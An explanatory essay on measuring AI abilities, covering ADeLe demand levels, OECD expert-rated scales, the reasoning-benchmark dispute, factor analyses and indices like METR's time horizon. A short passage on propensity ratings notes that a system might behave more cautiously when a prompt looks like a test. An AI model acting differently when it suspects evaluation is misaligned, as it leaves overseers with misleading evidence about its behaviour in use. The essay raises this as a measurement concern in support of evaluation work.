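Most of the work is still to be done, though. They describe large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and their published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Percentiles also stop showing much difference in ability fairly early. Under ADeLe's one-in-ten rule, a task that one person in 100 can do is only level 3. A system at the 99th percentile of ordinary adults could still be far from solving level 5 problems, and its percentile would hardly change as it improved to that level.

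Burnell and colleagues would test each system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the awkward result that a model becomes more "intelligent" when it gets better software. An expert's rating of a whole system also depends on its tools, but the expert may not notice this, since the evidence often comes from versions with different tools.

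### Rating systems or rating items

Once the tasks in a battery like ADeLe are rated, a company can run a new AI system on them the day it finishes the model. The OECD's method needs no test runs of its own, but experts have to give new ratings in each round, which is a serious disadvantage when models improve every few months.

Experts can rate a far wider range of abilities, however. ADeLe is limited to text and to questions with answers that someone can mark. The OECD scales include helping a person to get dressed, attracting a waiter's attention and deciding when to interrupt a group. Without expert judgement, abilities like these often could not realistically be rated.

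The OECD's results are also easier to understand. A minister who learns that robots are at level 2 for manipulation, and that unloading a dishwasher is at level 4, has a rough idea of what robots can't yet do reliably. An ability score of 4.3 for natural sciences needs a much longer explanation. But readers can also read too much into plain language. InvestmentNews opened its article by telling clerical workers that the most immediate risk of displacement is "now", although it later explained that the measure doesn't forecast job losses.

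Item ratings are much easier to check than the OECD's ratings of whole systems. Anyone who doubts that a question belongs at level 4 can read the question and the rubric, change the level and recalculate the score. A critic of the OECD's ratings can look up the benchmarks and examples, but the experts went from evidence to level in their heads, so the critic can't find exactly where their reasoning went wrong.

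One of the nine OECD scales already combines the two designs. José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on ADeLe, wrote the metacognition scale with Kexin-Jiang Chen. Its levels describe what a task demands instead of what a system can do, and it covers the same three aspects of metacognition as DeLeAn. Hernández-Orallo and Chen estimated the demands of each question in three existing benchmarks and compared them with the performance of language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were generally placed at levels 2 to 3, and the experts settled on level 2.

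The same approach could work for other scales that have tests, with experts filling in the levels that have none. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to choose levels that need new tests or competitions, and expected to start developing the tests and competitions in 2027.

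## What the scales show that a single benchmark score does not

Building an ability profile takes thousands of rated answers, which is far more work than looking up a percentage score. The extra work is worthwhile only if the profile shows things that the score can't. The dispute about whether language models can reason is a good test case.

### One model, four scores

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the dispute with the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. It scores close to the maximum on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. On OlymMATH, it solves 61.8% of the easy problems and 13.3% of the hard ones. It does worse on GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, than on the easy OlymMATH problems. People cite all three benchmarks as tests of reasoning, so either side could use this model as evidence.

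To explain the differences, Zhou and colleagues rated the items in 12 "reasoning" benchmarks with the DeLeAn rubrics. The table shows eight of them.

| Benchmark | Evidence that models… | Main levels for reasoning | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | can reason | About 1 | Low |
| GSM8K | can reason | Low | Low |
| MATH500 | can reason | 2–3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA | can reason | About 3 | Expert knowledge of science |
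| Big-Bench Extra Hard | can reason | 3–4 | Long and unusual tasks |
| OlymMATH Easy | can't reason | 3, some 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, unusual problems |
| OlymMATH Hard | can't reason | 4, a few 5 | The same, slightly higher |
| USAMO 2025 | can't reason | 4–5 | Long proofs, knowledge of mathematics |

Most of the positive claims come from benchmarks with low or moderate demands for reasoning, and most of the negative claims from benchmarks with high demands. All the benchmarks behind the negative claims date from 2025, while some behind the positive claims date from 2021. Part of the dispute therefore comes from differences in the age and difficulty of the tests people used.

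GPQA needs a different explanation, because it demands no more reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems. It mainly demands knowledge, which small models tend to lack. Companies often cite scores on a harder subset, GPQA Diamond, as evidence of reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, its questions demand more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning.

### Is the drop too large?

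The fall from 61.8% to 13.3% on OlymMATH is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rise in demand matters most for a system whose ability is close to the level of the items. The table shows this for three invented systems, using the earlier logistic curve with a steepness of 1.2.

| System's ability | Success at level 3 | Success at level 4 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 6 points |
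| 3.4 | 62% | 33% | 29 points |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

This also explains why some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models improve. If nearly all of a benchmark's items are at one level, scores will rise little until a model gets close to that level, then rise quickly.

But the DeepSeek model's score fell by 48 points, far more than the 29 points in the middle row. On a curve this steep, a drop that large would require the hard problems to be about two levels above the easy ones, but the profiles show a rise of one level at most. Either this model's curve is about twice as steep, or something besides logical and quantitative reasoning made the hard problems harder.

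Zhou and colleagues are inconsistent about whether OlymMATH's difficulty comes partly from demands other than reasoning. They say in their discussion that the small increases in length and unusualness don't seem decisive, but in their summary they list OlymMATH among the benchmarks whose difficulty often comes partly from such demands. The hard problems also require more abstraction and metacognition, so the profiles explain the direction of the drop in performance better than its size.

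### Long problems and hard problems

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) makes another well-known negative claim, that reasoning models don't really reason. It tested models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed on large ones, and the paper took this failure as evidence for its claim.

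Zhou and colleagues found that the puzzles' reasoning demands stay around levels 2 to 4, while volume, the scale for how long a task takes, rises much more. They concluded that the models failed mainly because the puzzles got longer.

Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the solution.

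| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is just as good at choosing a move in the last row as in the first, but its score collapses.

A critic could reply that keeping a long procedure on track is part of reasoning. Many people would hesitate to say someone understands long division if they always go wrong after 20 digits. DeLeAn puts length on a separate scale, so under its definitions the collapse is weak evidence about reasoning. The ratings can't show which definition is best, but they do show which demand changed, so the two sides can argue about that instead of a percentage.

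### Checking what a benchmark tests

Zhou and colleagues check benchmarks for two properties. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to test. It is specific if its items don't also demand a lot of other abilities. To check both, researchers can:

1. Write down which ability the benchmark is supposed to test.
2. Rate every item on all the scales.
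3. Count the items at each level of the intended ability, looking for gaps.
4. Look for items with a higher level on some other scale.

Zhou and colleagues found that the logic questions in the Civil Service Examination benchmark, 408 of which are in ADeLe, also require considerable ability on most of the other scales, except spatio-physical reasoning and verbal expression. A model could fail one because it misread a long paragraph. This makes the score a poor measure of logic specifically, though it is still useful to someone who wants to know how well a model does on civil service exams.

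TimeQA tests whether a model can use a passage of text to answer questions about when things happened. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, ADeLe has 379 TimeQA items that state the time explicitly and 348 that only imply it. Despite this mix, Zhou and colleagues found that the demands are low and cover a narrow range, so TimeQA has a problem with sensitivity.

However, DeLeAn has no scale for reasoning about time, so the raters had to judge TimeQA on related scales, such as logical and quantitative reasoning. Items with easy and hard timelines could get the same levels on all of these scales. There is good evidence that TimeQA is too easy, but weaker evidence that it is insensitive to temporal reasoning in particular.

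A test's sensitivity also depends on which systems take it. Suppose every item is at level 3 and the curve has a steepness of 1.2. Systems with abilities of 3 and 4 would score 50% and 77%, so the test separates them easily. Systems with abilities of 6 and 7 would score 97% and 99%, and a few wrong answer keys could hide the difference. GSM8K was a reasonable test for the models of 2021 and may still suit very small models.

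Specificity also needs a practical definition. The preprint counts any demand on another scale against a benchmark, but a low demand does little harm if every system tested can easily meet it.

Combining many benchmarks into one usually improves sensitivity because the items cover more levels, but reporting the result as a single average worsens specificity. Researchers can instead use item ratings to pick suitable questions from several benchmarks. Level 5 logic questions that demand little else would be ideal, but Zhou and colleagues found only a few in ADeLe.

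### Equal scores, different abilities

Across all of ADeLe, Llama-3.1-405B got 68.3% of the items right and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 69.8%. Their accuracy is nearly equal, although the Llama model is about 29 times larger.

The DeepSeek model and Llama have different strengths, because knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training a model to write out its steps mainly improves reasoning. The DeepSeek model would probably be the better choice for a scheduling puzzle that states all the relevant facts, and Llama for a question about an obscure chemical.

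The gains from reasoning training are clearest on difficult items. On the scales for mind modelling and identifying relevant information, Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary models generally plateau around level 4, while reasoning models still have some success at higher levels. The ADeLe Team also reports gains for GPT-5, including in interpreting what users want. Small distilled models did badly at spatio-physical reasoning, which may require both a large model and written reasoning, but ADeLe has few items that test it.

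Many companies publish radar charts that look like ability profiles, but most show percentage scores in different subjects. A model with 70% in logic and 50% in metacognition isn't necessarily better at logic, because the logic questions may have been easier. Ability scores take the levels of the questions into account, although the levels may not be equivalent across scales.

Profiles can also help explain why progress has slowed. When a larger model scores barely higher than a smaller one, it may be no more capable, or the test may have too few hard questions to show the difference. In both the Llama and the distilled DeepSeek families, Zhou and colleagues found that abilities rose little between the second-largest model and the largest, which they interpret as a sign of diminishing returns to size. But the last step in the DeepSeek family was only from 14 to 32 billion parameters, and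 two families are too few to establish a rule.

### Trends over time

Other researchers have since plotted the ability scores of 21 models against their release dates. They combined the 18 scales into ten groups and, for each group, drew a line through the models that no earlier model had beaten. The trends were close to linear in every group except attention, with no sign of a slowdown.

The volume scale has a natural unit, the time a competent person would need to complete a task. Except near the bottom, each level represents about ten times as much working time as the level below, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. A linear rise in level therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do. METR also found exponential growth, using a different set of tasks.

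On the other scales, "linear" means less because nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced. A line through record-setting models can't go down, so the rise is unsurprising. Some of the recent scores are also above 5, where they depend heavily on the assumption that every model fails at level 20. This assumption lowers very high scores, so it could make accelerating progress look steady.

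The sample has no Claude models. Adding them could only raise the record line or leave it unchanged, so AI may have reached a given level earlier than the analysis shows. All the tests were also text-only and without tools, so the trends don't show how quickly AI agents have improved.

### Matching AI to work

The workplace study by Prunty and colleagues illustrates a practical use. A manager who wants to automate part of a job can compare the abilities the work requires with the profiles of several AI systems. A system with a lower average might be the better choice if its weak points don't matter for the job.

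Prunty and colleagues measured the AI systems' levels, but not the levels each job requires. The points in their employee survey measure only how important each ability is relative to the others. A receptionist and a hostage negotiator might both give 40 points to understanding other people, although the negotiator needs a much higher level. Rating a sample of real tasks from each job would show this difference in level.

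### From abilities to propensities

A percentage score also can't show whether a system failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it tended not to. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of the questions in a quiz correctly. The first doesn't know the remaining answers, while the second knows many of them but replies "I'm not sure" whenever it has any doubt. Telling both to guess would help the second much more.

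Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address this problem by rating propensities, which are tendencies such as caution, as well as abilities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a secondary author on the ADeLe paper, calls this extension particularly exciting for AI safety. The hope is that it will help with alignment evaluations, which test whether a system tends to behave as intended, and control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would work if it didn't.

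Measuring a system's propensities would be valuable, but it is much harder than rating exam questions. A system is unlikely to hide its knowledge of chemistry, but it might behave more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. The measured propensity would then be a poor guide to the system's behavior in use.

### The case for one number

Single benchmark scores are cheap, usually appear soon after a model's release, and let anyone rank models. There is also statistical evidence that they capture most of the differences between models.

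This evidence comes from factor analyses, which look for shared causes behind test scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) review the earlier studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) present two new analyses.

| Study | Data | Result |
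|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 models, 12 tests | A general factor with 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing |
| Kearns, 2026 | Open LLM Leaderboard | One factor with 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variance |
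| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | One main component with 90% of the variance |

The percentages aren't fully comparable, because Kearns counts only the variance the tests share. The last study is also very small. But four of the five studies found a dominant general factor, and even the three factors in the 2023 study were related. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

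If one factor explains 75% of the variance in each of ten tests, and the rest is unrelated between tests, a plain average of the ten measures that factor very well. The unrelated parts mostly cancel out, adding only 0.25/10 = 0.025 to the variance of the average, while the shared factor adds 0.75. The shared factor would therefore account for about 97% of the variance in the average. Someone who only wants to know which models are generally stronger has little need for 18 scales.

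### What the general factor leaves out

The remaining 25% can still matter a lot for a particular task. If models' scores on a legal test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the part that the general factor doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 10 points (20 × √0.25). The difference between the legal scores of two models with the same general score would then have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

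The general factor also matters less when the models are similar. The large samples include both tiny models and very strong ones, so most differences are in overall strength. Someone choosing a model for a difficult job usually compares a few of the best. In a hypothetical sample, general ability has a variance of 75 and the other differences have a variance of 25. If the spread in general ability is a third as large among the best models, its variance falls to about 8. If the other differences stay the same, the general factor then explains only a quarter of the total. Restricting the range in this way nearly always weakens a general factor.

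The choice of tests also affects the result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its result partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, HumanEval, a programming test, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That correlation may be based on very few models, but it is a reason not to assume that scores on all tests rise and fall together.

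A strong general factor does not guarantee good predictions. *One Capability or Many?* studied 421 model configurations to find out whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something separate from general capability. It examined how the benchmarks grouped together, then tested how well a general index predicted scores left out of the index's calculation. The two methods gave different results for the economic benchmarks.

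ADeLe has profiles for too few models for factor analysis to show whether its 18 abilities are separate. Even if all the abilities rose together, the demand levels would still be useful because they show which questions on a test are hard, which a general score does not show.

### Three popular measures

The best-known single numbers in AI work in quite different ways.

The Epoch Capability Index uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of whole benchmarks, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks. This is an advantage because few models are tested on all of them.

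The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's scores on a fixed set of tests, which the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. The index is easy to understand and allows fair comparisons, since every model takes the same tests. When the company replaces tests that have become too easy, scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is the closest of the three to an ADeLe ability. Both come from a curve of success falling as demands rise, but METR uses only one demand, time.

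| Measure | What a score means | Does it change when other models are added? | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capability Index | A position on a scale with no fixed unit | Yes, because the difficulties are estimated again | Scores on benchmarks that a model hasn't taken |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | An average score on chosen tests | No | Rank on similar tests |
| METR time horizon | A length of human working time | No | Success on similar tasks of a known length |
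| ADeLe ability profile | A level of demand on each of 18 scales | No | Success on individual rated items |

If Epoch's scores shift slightly when new models arrive, the scores of all models shift, so the third column doesn't matter to someone choosing between two models today. It does matter when somebody fixes a threshold, such as a rule that any model above a certain score must have extra safety tests, because a model could then cross the threshold without changing.

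The time horizon is the easiest to explain, because everybody knows what an hour of work is. But very different tasks, such as copying 500 addresses by hand and finding a subtle bug, might both take two hours. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related fields, so a two-hour horizon there doesn't mean a model can do two hours of a nurse's or a lawyer's work.

### Choosing a measure

The Artificial Analysis index is enough for making a shortlist of generally strong models, and a profile would take more work without changing the list much. Epoch's index is better for following the whole field over several years, because it can link old benchmarks to new ones.

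METR's time horizon is a good starting point for judging how long an AI agent can work alone, but it is the task length at which an agent has only a 50% chance of success. Few employers would accept that success rate from a person, so the tasks they could safely delegate to an agent are probably much shorter.

An ability profile is most useful when the task is unusual or the candidates have similar overall scores. For example, an insurer choosing between two models could rate a few hundred of its own claims and find that most require careful reading but little specialist knowledge. That might favour a small reasoning model over a larger, more expensive one. The ratings would also show which claims are the most demanding, so the insurer could include those in a trial.

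Benchmark designers should use demand ratings before releasing a test. They can then find out, without running any models, whether their "reasoning" questions mostly test knowledge or whether nearly all of them are at the same level.
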